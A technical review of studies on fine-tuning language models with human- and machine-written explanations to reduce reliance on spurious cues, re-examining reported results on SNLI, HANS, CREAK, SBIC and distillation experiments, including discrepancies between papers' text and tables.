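| SNLI, Hard part | 73.68 | +1.56 (0.40) | −1.81 (0.50) |
| Hard subset | 73.82 | +2.04 (0.91) | −2.51 (1.60) |
| Gap between easy and hard | 14.70 | −2.04 (1.93) | +4.15 (2.85) |

With five seeds, a change has to be about 2.8 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level. The gains on the test set, CAD and the Hard part are significant, but those on HANS and the hard subset are not. Nor is the change in the gap, which is barely larger than its standard error.

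Another reason the HANS result is close to meaningless is that BART-Large scored 50.18%, which is chance, and almost certainly answered "entailment" for nearly every item. Explanations raised the score by 0.44 points, or about 130 of the 30,000 items, so the model was still following the word-overlap shortcut on almost all of them.

The CAD result is the best evidence of a benefit in this study, but the benefit is modest. Ross and colleagues found that BART-Large gained at most 2.6 points on CAD at any training-set size. Kavumba and colleagues reported an 11-point gain for the same model on CAD pairs with edited premises, but they used far more training data, some of it from ANLI. Ross and colleagues give only one score for all 1,600 edited test pairs from Kaushik and colleagues, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from pairs with edited premises, the more informative half of the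 test pairs.

A model that relies less on a cue may lose accuracy on the easy items. BART-Large's accuracy on the easy subset stayed at 88.5%, so the gap narrowed only because accuracy on the hard subset rose. The model may have relied less on cues, or it may have become slightly better overall. GPT-2 Large shows this expected loss more clearly. With 1,000 examples, its accuracy on the hard subset rose by 3.6 points and the gap narrowed by 8.5 points, which implies that accuracy on the easy subset fell by about 5 points, or roughly four of 76 items.

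#### What the reassigned explanations rule out

The researchers included the control to test whether explanations help only because writing any extra text acts as regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training examples too closely. Explanations reassigned from other examples did not work as well as real ones. They lowered BART-Large's accuracy on everything except HANS, and lowered BART-Base's score on the ordinary test set by 4.7 points. These runs presumably also had 2n training rows, so the extra rows alone cannot account for the gains from real explanations.

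The damage to BART-Base also shows that training on explanations placed after the label can change which label the model chooses, because the same weights produce both. This was impossible with Jang and Lukasiewicz's separate predictor.

It is less clear which part of an explanation helps. Reassigning the explanations breaks the link between each explanation and its two sentences. If the researchers ignored the labels when reassigning, it also breaks the link between explanation and label, so a contradiction might come with the "just because" wording of a neutral pair. Borrowing explanations only from examples with the same label, as Kumar and Talukdar did when they tested their classifier, would have separated the two effects.

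For two of the four models in this test, reassigned explanations led to higher HANS scores than real ones. T5-Large lost 1.13 points with real explanations and gained 3.02 with reassigned ones. The paper doesn't explain why. If reassigned explanations can raise a HANS score by three points, similar gains from real explanations, such as GPT-2 Large's, are weak evidence that the model learned anything from their content.

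### Whether the measures agree

If explanations reduced reliance on cues in general, a model that gained on one robustness measure should usually gain on the others. Ross and colleagues correlated the effects of explanations on each pair of measures, across all models and training-set sizes. The correlation between CAD and HANS was only 0.271, which is not significantly different from zero with 36 combinations of model and size. Both can still be good tests, since they involve different shortcuts, but a gain on one is weak evidence of a gain on the other.

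The effect on the Hard part of SNLI correlated more strongly with the effect on the ordinary test set (0.888) than with the effect on any robustness measure, so much of the apparent change in robustness on the Hard part may be a general rise or fall in accuracy. The paper stresses the weaker correlations between ordinary accuracy and other measures (0.561 for HANS, for example) and concludes that explanations affect robustness beyond their effect on ordinary accuracy. That may be right, but noise in the measures would also lower the correlations. HANS scores are noisy when they are near chance, and so are results from subsets of 76 and 333 items.

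### Commonsense questions and three kinds of explanation

On the commonsense questions, the results varied more from model to model. With 1,000 training questions, T5-Base gained 3.4 points on the test set and 3.7 on the hard subset. According to the paper, the other gains on the hard subset were about as large as their standard errors. With all 7,598 questions, no model's test accuracy changed by more than a point.

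The hard subset was no harder than the whole test set. BART-Large, trained on 1,000 questions with labels alone, scored 49.7% on the subset and 49.0% on the whole set. Ross and colleagues suggest that the dataset contains few cues for models to exploit, and that explanations may matter more in datasets with more cues. If most of the 43 cues are noise, as the cues' low scores suggest, the subset could not have shown an effect either way.

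These results help explain an earlier one. With CoS-E explanations, Jang and Lukasiewicz's single T5-Base model scored 4.3 points lower on the five-choice questions than with label-only training. With ECQA explanations for the same questions, T5-Base showed almost no change when trained on the full set. This supports the view that poor explanations caused much of the earlier loss, although the label-only copies of each question may have helped too.

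ECQA has three kinds of explanation for each question, which allowed the researchers to test whether the content matters. One question asks where you would get a dog if you do not have one, and the right answer is "pet store". The positive explanation describes what a pet store sells. The negative one goes through the wrong answers, noting for example that a dog at a neighbour's house belongs to the neighbour. The free-flow version combines both in one paragraph. The main experiments used positive explanations. The table shows how each kind changed test accuracy with 1,000 questions and five seeds:

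| Model | Labels only | Positive | Free-flow | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-Base | 32.4 | 0.0 | −1.4 | −3.5 |
| BART-Large | 48.3 | +2.2 | −2.3 | −4.1 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 30.6 | +2.3 | +2.6 | +0.9 |
| T5-Large | 60.4 | +1.2 | +1.0 | −1.1 |

Negative explanations gave the worst result for all four models. Free-flow explanations also hurt BART-Large, the focus of the paper's discussion. The other three models only partly followed this pattern, although the paper describes their trend as similar. GPT-2 Medium gained from all three kinds of explanation, and T5-Large gained from free-flow ones. The figures are rough, as BART-Large's gain from positive explanations was 2.2 points here but 1.5 in the main experiment, which used ten seeds.

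The result for BART-Large is still surprising, because earlier studies had found it helpful to explain why an answer is right compared with the alternatives. Length is one possible reason, since positive explanations average 29 tokens, negative ones 60 and free-flow ones 62. To test this, the researchers cut the longer kinds off at 96 tokens, the maximum for positive explanations, and BART-Large still lost 5.3 points with negative explanations and 3.3 with free-flow ones. They conclude that content matters rather than length. But the cutoff equalizes only the maximum length. A typical negative explanation is well under 96 tokens, so it stayed about twice as long as a typical positive one.

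They suggest that an explanation helps more when it stays close to the topic of the right answer. In the pet store example, the negative explanation is about street dogs, the neighbour's dog, parks and rugs, so after the correct label the model trains on a long passage about the wrong answers.

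## Planted cues and explanation-first training, 2023

Ross and colleagues studied cues already in their training data, so they could not set a cue's strength or be sure which test items it affected. Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, planted the cues themselves. They also trained their models to write the explanation before the label, reversing the order used in the 2022 study. Training on explanations greatly reduced the accuracy their largest model lost to the planted cues on two of the four datasets. This is the clearest positive result so far, but the cues were far stronger than most natural ones, and they did not train a label-first model for comparison.

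### How to plant a cue by filtering

Ludan and colleagues planted a cue by choosing which examples to keep, without editing any text. Suppose the task is to decide whether a social media post is offensive, and the cue is an "@" sign, which appears when a post mentions another user. They would keep only 500 offensive posts that contain the sign and 500 harmless posts that do not. Each post is real and correctly labeled, but the "@" sign predicts the label every time in this training set.

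The 500 test items did not go through this filter, so a model that relies on the sign will get many of them wrong. One of the paper's examples is a harmless post to @AnonymousCookie about looking forward to the new Planet of the Apes film. GPT-3 called it offensive after training on labels alone.

The experiments used four tasks with two possible answers each, and every dataset came with human explanations:

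- e-SNLI, with neutral and contradiction merged, so that the model only decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis
- CREAK, where the model judges whether a claim about a well-known person or thing is true
- ComVE, where it picks the more sensible of two sentences
- SBIC, where it decides whether a post is offensive

The four main cues were the same for every dataset. An input had the sentence-length cue if it was longer than the median, the present-tense cue if its first verb was in the present tense, and the plural-noun cue if its first noun was plural. For the embedding-cluster cue, a program turned each input into a list of numbers representing its meaning and sorted the inputs into two groups. Inputs in one of these groups had the cue, which people would find hard to spot by reading the examples.

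### Why writing the explanation first could help

A single network wrote both the explanation and the label. Given the claim that the kidney is the central organ for circulating blood, the explanation-first model wrote that the organ central to circulating blood is the heart, then answered "false".

As in the earlier pipelines, the label probably depends mostly on the explanation, so the cue has to work mainly by making the explanation support the wrong label. That may be difficult, because an explanation about kidneys has to mention some fact about kidneys or hearts, and a large model has already learned the relevant facts. Ludan and colleagues did not test this mechanism, but they suggest more generally that explanations direct the model to features people find relevant.

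Explanations should protect less against spurious cues when they can be uninformative. For the claim that Alan Greenspan was a comedian, the model's explanation began with "False" and only called the claim outlandish. In SBIC, the explanation for a harmless post can be the stock sentence "this post does not imply anything offensive", which a model could choose from the cue alone.

### Accuracy drop and prediction-cue correlation

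The first measure is the accuracy drop, the difference in accuracy between two versions of a model, one trained on 1,000 unfiltered examples and the other on 1,000 filtered ones. Ludan and colleagues tested both versions on the same items and computed the drop separately for label-only training and for training with explanations.

The second measure, the prediction-cue correlation, shows whether the model's answers follow the cue. Of the 500 test items, let a be the number that have the cue and that the model calls offensive, and b the number that have the cue and that it calls harmless. Let c and d be the corresponding numbers for items without the cue. The correlation is

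(ad − bc) / √[ (a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d) ].

Suppose a test set has 250 items with the cue and 250 without it, and the model calls 175 of the first group and 75 of the second offensive. Then a = 175, b = 75, c = 75 and d = 175. The numerator is 30,625 − 5,625 = 25,000, the denominator is 250 × 250 = 62,500, and the correlation is 0.4. In a balanced case like this one, the correlation equals the difference between the rates at which the model calls items offensive with and without the cue, here 70% and 30%. A model that answers from the cue alone has a correlation of 1.

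A perfect model would score close to zero on most of these test sets, because the cue and the correct label are nearly unrelated. The exception is SBIC, where the embedding-cluster cue has a correlation of 0.378 with the correct label in the unfiltered training sample. Even a model that did not use the cue would probably score well above zero on SBIC.

Both measures can be misleading. A method that lowers accuracy on unfiltered data leaves less room for a drop, and the answers of a model that guesses at random don't correlate with the cue. Accuracy after training on the filtered data therefore also matters.

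### Results for the largest GPT-3 model

The main results come from davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights. The table averages over the four cues and shows accuracy without and with a planted cue in brackets.

| Dataset | Drop, labels only | Drop, with explanations | Correlation, labels only | Correlation, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 20.3 (91.6 → 71.4) | 4.9 (89.2 → 84.4) | 0.49 | 0.18 |
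| CREAK | 15.1 (84.2 → 69.1) | 6.0 (85.0 → 79.1) | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| SBIC | 11.2 (79.0 → 67.9) | 4.7 (75.0 → 70.4) | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| ComVE | 5.1 (97.0 → 91.9) | 3.9 (95.6 → 91.7) | 0.14 | 0.10 |

(The SBIC correlations are averages of the figures for the individual cues, which differ from the averages printed in the paper.)

Training on explanations had a large benefit on e-SNLI and CREAK by every measure. With a cue planted, it raised accuracy by 13 points on e-SNLI and 10 on CREAK. The biggest gain was with the sentence-length cue on CREAK, where accuracy rose from 60.4% to 80.2%. With the embedding-cluster cue on e-SNLI, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 89.2%, the same as without any cue.

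On SBIC, explanations shrank the accuracy drop by 6.5 points, but 4 of those points came from lower accuracy on unfiltered data, and accuracy with a planted cue rose by only 2.5. On ComVE, accuracy with a planted cue was 0.2 points lower with explanations, so the drop was smaller only because accuracy on unfiltered data was also lower. Davinci barely used the cues on ComVE even without explanations. Ludan and colleagues note that explanations helped most where label-only training had produced predictions that correlated strongly with the cue.

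The paper reports one accuracy for each combination of dataset, cue and training method, with no measure of variation between runs. With 500 test items, sampling error is roughly two points for an accuracy near 75%. One SBIC result suggests that the total noise is larger. The model trained on explanations scored 80.6% with the plural-noun cue planted and 75.0% without it, although the cue should have made the task harder. Small differences are therefore weak evidence, but the overall pattern is consistent. Explanations raised accuracy in 12 of the 16 combinations of dataset and cue, and lowered the correlation in 15.

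Each dataset also had one cue of its own, and these results were less consistent. For e-SNLI, the cue was a word such as "woman" or "girl" in the premise, and explanations raised accuracy from 55.8% to 86.6%. On the other three datasets, explanations lowered accuracy slightly. For SBIC, the cue was the "@" sign, which also appears in the Planet of the Apes post that the paper uses to introduce its method. Accuracy on SBIC fell from 42.6% to 38.3%, and the correlation between the model's predictions and the cue was still 0.915 with explanations, so the model was answering almost entirely from the sign.

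### The cost for smaller models

When no cue was planted, Davinci lost up to 4 points from explanations, except on CREAK, where it gained slightly. Smaller models lost much more. The next table shows the effect of explanations on the four GPT-3 models, averaged over the four datasets and, where a cue was planted, over the four main cues.

| Model | Weights | Accuracy lost without a cue | Accuracy gained with a cue | Correlation, labels only → with explanations |
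|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2.7 billion | 13.2 | 1.8 | 0.73 → 0.61 |
| Babbage | 6.7 billion | 6.4 | 5.1 | 0.68 → 0.51 |
| Curie | 13 billion | 5.1 | 8.4 | 0.56 → 0.33 |
| Davinci | 175 billion | 1.8 | 6.3 | 0.39 → 0.20 |

Ludan and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more, probably because they write better explanations. The penalty from training on explanations does fall steadily with model size, but the gain is largest for Curie. Davinci may have gained less because it already relied less on the cues after label-only training.

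A smaller accuracy drop can make a method look better than it is, as Ada's results on e-SNLI show. Ada's drop shrank by 15.2 points, from 29.0 to 13.8, about as much as davinci's. But 11.6 of those points came from lower accuracy without a cue. With a cue planted, Ada's accuracy rose only from 59.1% to 62.7%, on a task where guessing gives 50%.

The problem is worse for T5-Base. On e-SNLI without a cue, its accuracy was 86.6% after label-only training and 55.6% after training with explanations. With a cue, the figures were 68.2% and 45.2%. Both robustness measures still improved, because a model with below-chance accuracy has little accuracy to lose and does not follow the cue closely. T5-Base trained for only about 500 steps at a low learning rate, so it may not have learned to finish an explanation with a usable label. Its accuracy did not collapse when Ross and colleagues trained it label-first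 on 1,000 examples, but their other training settings also differed, so the order may not be the reason.

The study has no label-first condition for any model, so it cannot show whether davinci's gains came from writing the explanation before the label or simply from training on explanations.

### How strong the cue has to be

In the main experiments, the cue matched the label in every training example. Ludan and colleagues also tested weaker versions of the embedding-cluster cue on e-SNLI by adding examples that broke the pattern. They measured cue strength as the correlation between cue and label in the training data. If half of the examples have the cue, a strength of 0.8 means 900 of 1,000 examples follow the pattern and 100 break it.

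| Cue strength | Examples that break the pattern | Accuracy, labels only | Accuracy, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 91.4 | 86.8 |
| 0.6 | 200 | 85.8 | 82.8 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 84.2 | 87.0 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 81.0 | 86.8 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 61.4 | 79.8 |

Explanations lowered accuracy at cue strengths of 0.2 and 0.6 and raised it at strengths of about 0.8 and above. The result comes from one cue on one dataset, so the threshold is approximate.

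The last two rows also suggest a remedy that takes less work than writing explanations. Replacing 50 of the 1,000 examples with ones that break the pattern raised the accuracy of label-only training by 19.6 points, while adding explanations to all 1,000 raised it by 18.4. Someone who knows the cue and can find a few dozen counterexamples may not need explanations, though explanations have the advantage of requiring no knowledge of the cue.

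Natural cues are usually much weaker by this measure. In SNLI, "nobody is" occurs only in contradictions, but in so few pairs that its correlation with the contradiction label across the whole training set is about 0.08. A model that learns this cue still has to learn something else to label the other pairs, but a perfect planted cue is enough to label all the training data correctly, so label-only training doesn't require the model to learn the task. Davinci's gains are therefore weak evidence about ordinary datasets. They are more relevant to small datasets from a narrow source, where an accidental feature might separate the labels completely.

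The difference also helps explain why the effect of more data was the opposite of what Ross and colleagues found. Their gains from explanations mostly faded as the training set grew. Ludan and colleagues increased theirs from 1,000 to 4,000 examples, with the cue still perfect, and label-only training got worse. On SBIC with the present-tense cue, its accuracy fell from 78.6% to 65.4%, while accuracy with explanations stayed at about 77%. Over four such settings on ComVE and SBIC, explanations went from being about a point behind to being 8.4 points ahead. More examples of a natural cue usually bring more counterexamples as well, but more examples of a perfect cue only reinforce it. (The larger runs went through the data once instead of four times, at a higher learning rate, so the amount of data was not the only change.)

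### Reassigned and machine-written explanations

To test whether the content of the explanations matters, Ludan and colleagues gave each training example an explanation from another example with the same label. The explanation still supported the right label but had nothing to do with the input. The control in the 2022 study may have mixed explanations from different labels.

They ran this control on CREAK and e-SNLI with three of the cues. Compared with label-only training, reassigned explanations raised accuracy by an average of 2.85 points and real ones by 10.25, so most of the benefit depends on explanations that fit their examples.

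#### Did the explanations distract the model from the cue?

The authors were surprised that irrelevant explanations helped. They suggest that the explanations "distracted" the model, which then "forgot" the cue. They leave this idea for others to test, and their results give it little support.

The model's answers still clearly depended on the cue after training with reassigned explanations, so it had not forgotten the cue. With the present-tense cue on CREAK, the correlation between answers and cue was 0.319 with reassigned explanations and 0.305 with labels alone. With the sentence-length cue, the correlation was 0.457 with reassigned explanations, down from 0.847 with labels alone.

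For the embedding-cluster cue, the correlation was −0.427 on CREAK and −0.303 on e-SNLI, which would mean that the model had learned to use the cue backwards rather than forgotten it. A more likely explanation is that the two clusters' numbers were swapped. The clustering program assigns them arbitrarily, so running it again could reverse the sign. On CREAK, a correlation of +0.427 would also fit the accuracy of 74.8%, which lies between the results for label-only training and for real explanations.

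The signs matter because the paper averages signed values, so positive and negative values cancel out. Its averages for reassigned explanations, 0.116 on CREAK and 0.134 on e-SNLI, are lower than those for real explanations (0.253 and 0.192), which makes irrelevant text look like the better remedy. Without the signs, the averages for reassigned explanations are 0.40 and 0.34, higher than with real explanations and lower than with labels alone. This agrees with the accuracy results.

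The small remaining benefit may come from the label information in the reassigned explanations, though nobody has tested this. An explanation taken from another entailment example still reads like an explanation of an entailment, so the model can learn to infer the label from that wording. This would weaken the direct link between cue and label.

A later experiment without planted cues is also evidence against simple distraction, the idea that any extra text would be enough. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral 7B to rate how natural a conversation sounds, and replaced the explanations in its training data with random words. Words from a dictionary helped little, and on several test sets did no better than label-only training. Random words taken from the real explanations helped more, and the explanations themselves helped most. On a set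 of conversations rated by experts, the mean squared error was 0.0175 with labels alone, 0.0141 with words drawn from the explanations according to their frequency, and 0.0117 with the original explanations.

Dhaini and colleagues found that swapping explanations among the examples in a prompt typically lowered accuracy compared with using well-matched explanations, although sometimes only a little. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so this is weak evidence about training.

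#### Explanations written by the model

Ludan and colleagues also replaced the human explanations with ones written by davinci. They started with a pool of ten examples explained by humans. For each new example, they prompted davinci with ten examples from the pool, the new example and its correct label, and asked for an explanation. They then added the newly explained example to the pool, and repeated the process until every training example had an explanation.

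Machine-written explanations produced about four-fifths of the accuracy gain that human ones did, raising accuracy by 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 on e-SNLI, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human explanations. On CREAK, they reduced the correlation with the cue even more than human explanations did.

Davinci generated these explanations using only the correct label, a few human-written examples and what it had already learned. This suggests that the explanations helped more by getting the model to draw on its earlier training instead of the cue than by teaching it new facts.

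#### Ten balanced examples in the prompt

Changing the prompt was simpler and also recovered much of the lost accuracy. The researchers took the e-SNLI models trained on labels and a planted cue, and prompted them with ten examples in which the cue did not predict the label. Average accuracy rose from 71.4% to 79.8% without further training. When the ten examples included explanations, accuracy rose only to 74.4%, perhaps because these models had been trained to answer with a label alone. Training on explanations gave 84.4%, higher than either prompt.

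### Where the text and the tables disagree

Several figures in Ludan and colleagues' paper conflict. On CREAK, the results section reports that explanations reduced the accuracy drop by 11.3 points, but the main table and the abstract of the July 2023 conference version both give 9.1. The text also gives an average accuracy gain from explanations of 6.9 points across all four datasets, but the gain computed from the table is about 6.3.

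Both discrepancies seem to come from a single number, davinci's average accuracy on CREAK with explanations. The text would be right if that average were 81.2%, but the table gives 79.1%, which matches the results for the individual cues.

The e-SNLI results for the present-tense cue are more troubling because two tables report different accuracies for the same conditions. In the main table, accuracy is 76.0% with labels alone and 86.6% with explanations, a gain of 10.6 points. In the table for reassigned explanations, the accuracies are 85.8% and 88.0%, a gain of 2.2 points. This discrepancy affects the finding that reassigned explanations keep a quarter of the benefit, since they would keep nearly two-fifths with the main table's figures.

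The embedding-cluster cue on e-SNLI also has two sets of results. Accuracy rises from 70.6% to 89.2% in the main table, but from 61.4% to 79.8% in the cue-strength experiment. The gain is almost the same, although both accuracies are more than nine points lower in the second set. If these figures come from repeated training runs, a single run of this experiment is not very reliable.

On SBIC, the paper reports an average correlation of 0.161 for models trained with explanations, but its figures for the four cues average 0.287. The reported average is correct if the correlation for the sentence-length cue is 0.166, as in an appendix table, rather than 0.670, as in the main table. The appendix lists 0.670 for training on 4,000 examples, so the main table may contain a result copied from the larger runs. Using the main table's figures for each cue, explanations reduced the average SBIC correlation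 by 0.085, less than half the reported 0.202.

None of this reverses the main finding. Even with the less favorable present-tense figures, explanations raised accuracy by almost 11 points on e-SNLI, and the average gain over the four datasets would be about 5.7 points. There is good evidence that explanations helped davinci on CREAK and e-SNLI, but the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain.

### Do planted cues still mislead newer models?

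OpenAI has since retired the GPT-3 models, and a newer model might know a task well enough to ignore a planted cue. Experiments with open models up to 2026 suggest that fine-tuning can still teach models to rely on such cues, though not every pattern in the data causes harm.

The closest comparison is *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), in which Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. They filtered the data so that reviews mentioning the ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2. They reversed this pattern at test time, which is a harsher test than making the cue uninformative, and the model lost accuracy. They also attached tags naming each review's topics, which made the cue easier to find.

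To fix this, they added an instruction to the training prompts telling the model to give reviews that mention ambiance a higher score, then left the instruction out at test time. The best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy. Instructions that named another topic, such as food, worked much less well. Unlike training on explanations, the method therefore requires someone to know the cue.

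Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, planted an ambiance cue in open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then trained the models further on their own outputs using methods that reward consistent answers. This reduced reliance on the cue in half of 173 runs, as would be expected by chance. The study cannot show how often planting a cue succeeds, because the researchers excluded runs where the first stage of training failed to produce the unwanted behavior.

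Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, found more varied effects. They trained Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights, using ordinary fine-tuning and two methods that learn from good and bad answers. Either 10% or 90% of the training data contained a spurious pattern. Most of the patterns were in the answers rather than the inputs; for example, correct answers might always contain a date.

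Raising the share from 10% to 90% often lowered accuracy, but not always, so a model evidently does not have to adopt a pattern in its training data as a rule. When the pattern made "no answer" the correct response to questions about a document, the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning fell from 46.5% to 10.8%. The 70-billion-weight model fell furthest, to 7.0%, so its larger size did not help there. When correct answers contained an irrelevant date, accuracy rose slightly, from 39.9% to 42.3%. When all correct answers to arithmetic problems were in the range from 1 to 5, the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning rose from 53.8% to 64.3%, but the accuracy of the other two methods fell.

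Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, propose an explanation of when models learn spurious correlations from fine-tuning. The way people select training data can tie a hidden trait to the task. If every example has both, fine-tuning cannot separate them, and the model learns both. Ludan and colleagues' filter is a simple case, because it selects examples in which the cue and the label always go together.

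In this account, the weight change from each training example has one part due to the trait and another due to the task. The trait pushes the weights in nearly the same direction every time, so its effects add up, while a varied task pushes them in many directions. Under these assumptions, the strongest direction in the total weight change approximates the trait, and one can find it without knowing what the trait is. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tune a model once to find this direction, discard the result, and train again while blocking changes along it.

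The experiments tested the method on traits in a model's writing, not on cues in its input. Fine-tuning a model with 1.5 billion weights on right-leaning financial posts raised its probability of giving right-leaning answers on unrelated political topics from 0.336 to 0.473. Blocking the direction reduced this to 0.397. In a coding model with 32 billion weights trained on insecure code, blocking the direction eliminated the harmful answers to unrelated questions and preserved 98% of the performance on the training task.

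None of these four studies trained models on explanations, but the 2026 account suggests another reason why explanations might reduce reliance on a planted cue. Varied explanations give the model much more to learn about the task, while the cue remains a single repeated signal. Stock phrases also push the weights in the same direction every time, so on this view they should help less than specific explanations.

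## Machine-written explanations: placement, word order and scale, 2024 to 2026

Human explanations are expensive to collect. Camburu and colleagues needed more than 6,000 crowd workers for e-SNLI, and few other tasks have a comparable corpus. Once large language models could write plausible explanations, researchers began training on those instead. For *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025), Zhu, Xu and colleagues wanted explanations for 20,000 examples in each of 18 datasets, and had GPT-3.5 write them because human annotation on that scale would have cost too much.

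In distillation, a large model (the teacher) writes the explanations and a smaller one (the student) trains on them. The teacher usually receives the correct answer and has to justify it, much like the e-SNLI crowd workers.

Machine-written explanations may carry less information than human ones. *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) compares both kinds on e-SNLI. Compared with no explanations, GPT-4o's explanations raised accuracy by 17 to 19 points, Gemma2's by 8 to 9, and human ones by 29. Gains this large suggest that the classifiers received the explanation as input when predicting the label. If so, the ranking partly reflects how clearly each kind of explanation revealed the label.

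In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided the question of order by making explanation writing a separate task. A teacher model wrote the explanations after seeing about ten worked examples. The student trained on two versions of each input, with one prefix for predicting the label and another for writing the explanation. At test time it wrote only the label, so the explanations added computation only during training. As in predict-then-explain, the explanations could affect the label only through the shared weights. But here the student wrote its explanation without seeing a label, so it had to work out from the input alone which answer to explain.

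### The same explanation before or after the label

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, asked why explanations help small student models. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, reasoning that a model writes out step by step.) Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote the explanations, and the students were GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B. The paper does not give the size of GPT-2, but it mentions a 44th layer, which only the 1.5-billion-weight version has.

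Each student trained on three sets of multiple-choice questions: CommonsenseQA (five choices), OpenBookQA (elementary science, four choices) and QuaRel (physical comparisons, two choices). The table gives accuracy for one student on one set, and the average over all nine combinations of student and set.

| Text trained along with the label | GPT-2 on CommonsenseQA | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|
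| None (label-only training) | 63.11 | 64.9 |
| Explanation before the label | 67.20 | 69.9 |
| Explanation after the label | 70.92 | 73.2 |
| Scrambled explanation before the label | 34.56 | 32.7 |
| Scrambled explanation after the label | 69.56 | 72.0 |
| 15 key tokens of the explanation, after the label | 71.30 | 74.2 |
| The same key tokens, scrambled | 71.24 | 73.8 |
| 15 words similar to the label, after the label | 63.81 | 64.8 |

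Explanations helped in both positions, but they helped more after the label, which had also been the better order with human explanations. OpenBookQA and QuaRel have only about 500 test questions each, so a single score has a standard error of about two points, but putting the label first scored higher in all nine combinations, by 0.6 to 9.0 points.

Even when the explanation comes before the label, the answer can come before the reasoning. One of the paper's explanations begins "The answer is B because bodybuilders typically have more strength than nerds." A student trained to produce this text before the label still gives its answer first, then explains it, then repeats it. The more explanations open this way, the less we can learn about reasoning before answering from comparing the two orders.

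Wadhwa and colleagues also measured the probability GPT-2 gave the correct label at each layer, to see how early it settles on an answer. In 80% of the questions that all versions of the model got right, the version trained with explanations after the label gave the correct label a probability above 0.6 from layer 32. The explanation-first version reached that level at about layer 39, and the label-only version at layer 44. Training with the explanation after the label had evidently changed how the model processed the question, but reaching a high probability earlier does not mean that it used better evidence.

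### Scrambled explanations and key words

Scrambled explanations use the words of each example's own explanation in random order. When placed after the label, they kept 86% of the average gain, so most of the benefit did not depend on grammar or on a sequence of reasoning steps.

Explanations with shuffled words sharply reduced the students' accuracy when placed before the label. On QuaRel, where guessing would give 50%, the students scored 32.9%, 45.3% and 20.5%. This is weaker evidence than it looks that coherent reasoning matters in that position, because the students seem to have stopped giving usable answers. A related experiment, in which the researchers masked many of the words in explanations placed before the label, shows how this could happen. The students often wrote long runs of mask symbols, in many cases until they hit the length limit, and with 60% of the words masked they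 did worse than with label-only training. When masked explanations came after the label, they still helped with up to 60% of the words masked. Beyond that, accuracy returned to the label-only level.

To test whether extra computation was enough, Wadhwa and colleagues trained GPT-2 with meaningless filler tokens before the label. Accuracy rose up to about 11 tokens, then levelled off and eventually fell, never reaching the accuracy achieved with real explanations. This control covers only one student model and the position before the label, so it does not show that length is irrelevant for explanations that come after the label.

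The bottom row of the table shows a better control for that. For each label, the researchers took the 15 words closest to it in meaning, as measured by word2vec, an older method, and placed them after the label. These words fit the label but have no connection to the particular question, so a student can learn to predict them from the label alone. Adding them brought no gain. The researchers also selected 15 tokens from the actual explanation, using gradients to estimate which parts most affected the label in a fine-tuned GPT-2. Those tokens did at least as well as the full explanation, which averaged 36 tokens.

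The gain therefore seems to come from words that connect the question to its answer. In the example above, the selected tokens include "strength", "throw" and "faster". To predict "strength" after the label, a student has to use the question's information about pitching. This fits the earlier finding that attention supervision worked only when it pointed to the words people had mentioned. It counts against the purely regularizing effect that Shah and colleagues suggested.

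People were only moderately good at picking the useful words. Crowd workers chose up to 15 words from each of about 2,000 QuaRel explanations, and GPT-2 trained on their choices scored 67.06%, compared with 59.05% from labels alone and 71.04% from full explanations. Their choices included only 59% of the tokens selected using gradients. Judging from the reported overlap, the workers also chose about a fifth fewer words, which may account for part of the difference.

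*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, a 2026 study of a safety classifier, includes a test that none of these controls covers, giving a student a real explanation written for another question.

### Do explanations make the model learn more from its mistakes?

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking*, propose a reason why explanations work better after the answer. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large and T5-Large on 12 tasks, including arithmetic and commonsense questions, with explanations written by GPT-3.5. Putting the explanation after the answer gave higher accuracy than putting it first in 18 of the 24 comparisons, lower accuracy in four and the same in two.

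On CommonsenseQA, GPT-2 Large scored 52.66% with labels only, 56.42% with the explanation after the answer and 34.97% with it before. Wadhwa and colleagues also found that putting the explanation after the answer worked better, but here putting it first was much worse than using no explanation.

According to Chen and colleagues, an explanation after the answer acts as an "error amplifier". A student model that answers wrongly then generates a justification for the wrong answer, so its explanation differs more from the teacher's. This increases the loss on questions the student gets wrong, and training concentrates on them. Their model wrongly answered that Nicole Kidman would be a bad choice to play the comic-book character Psylocke, and its explanation described Psylocke, who is female, as male. As evidence, they tracked the loss of GPT-2 Large on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions.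 The gap in loss between questions it got right and wrong grew during training when the answer came first, but stayed small when the explanation came first.

During training, however, the student is given the correct answer before it predicts the explanation, as in any label-first training, so it is never trained to justify a wrong answer.

The gap in loss may have a simpler cause. A teacher's explanation usually contains the answer, so when the explanation comes first, the student can easily predict the answer even to a hard question. When the answer comes first, the student has to predict it from the question alone, and its loss is higher on hard questions. The same happens in label-only training, so this part of the gap cannot explain why adding explanations helps.

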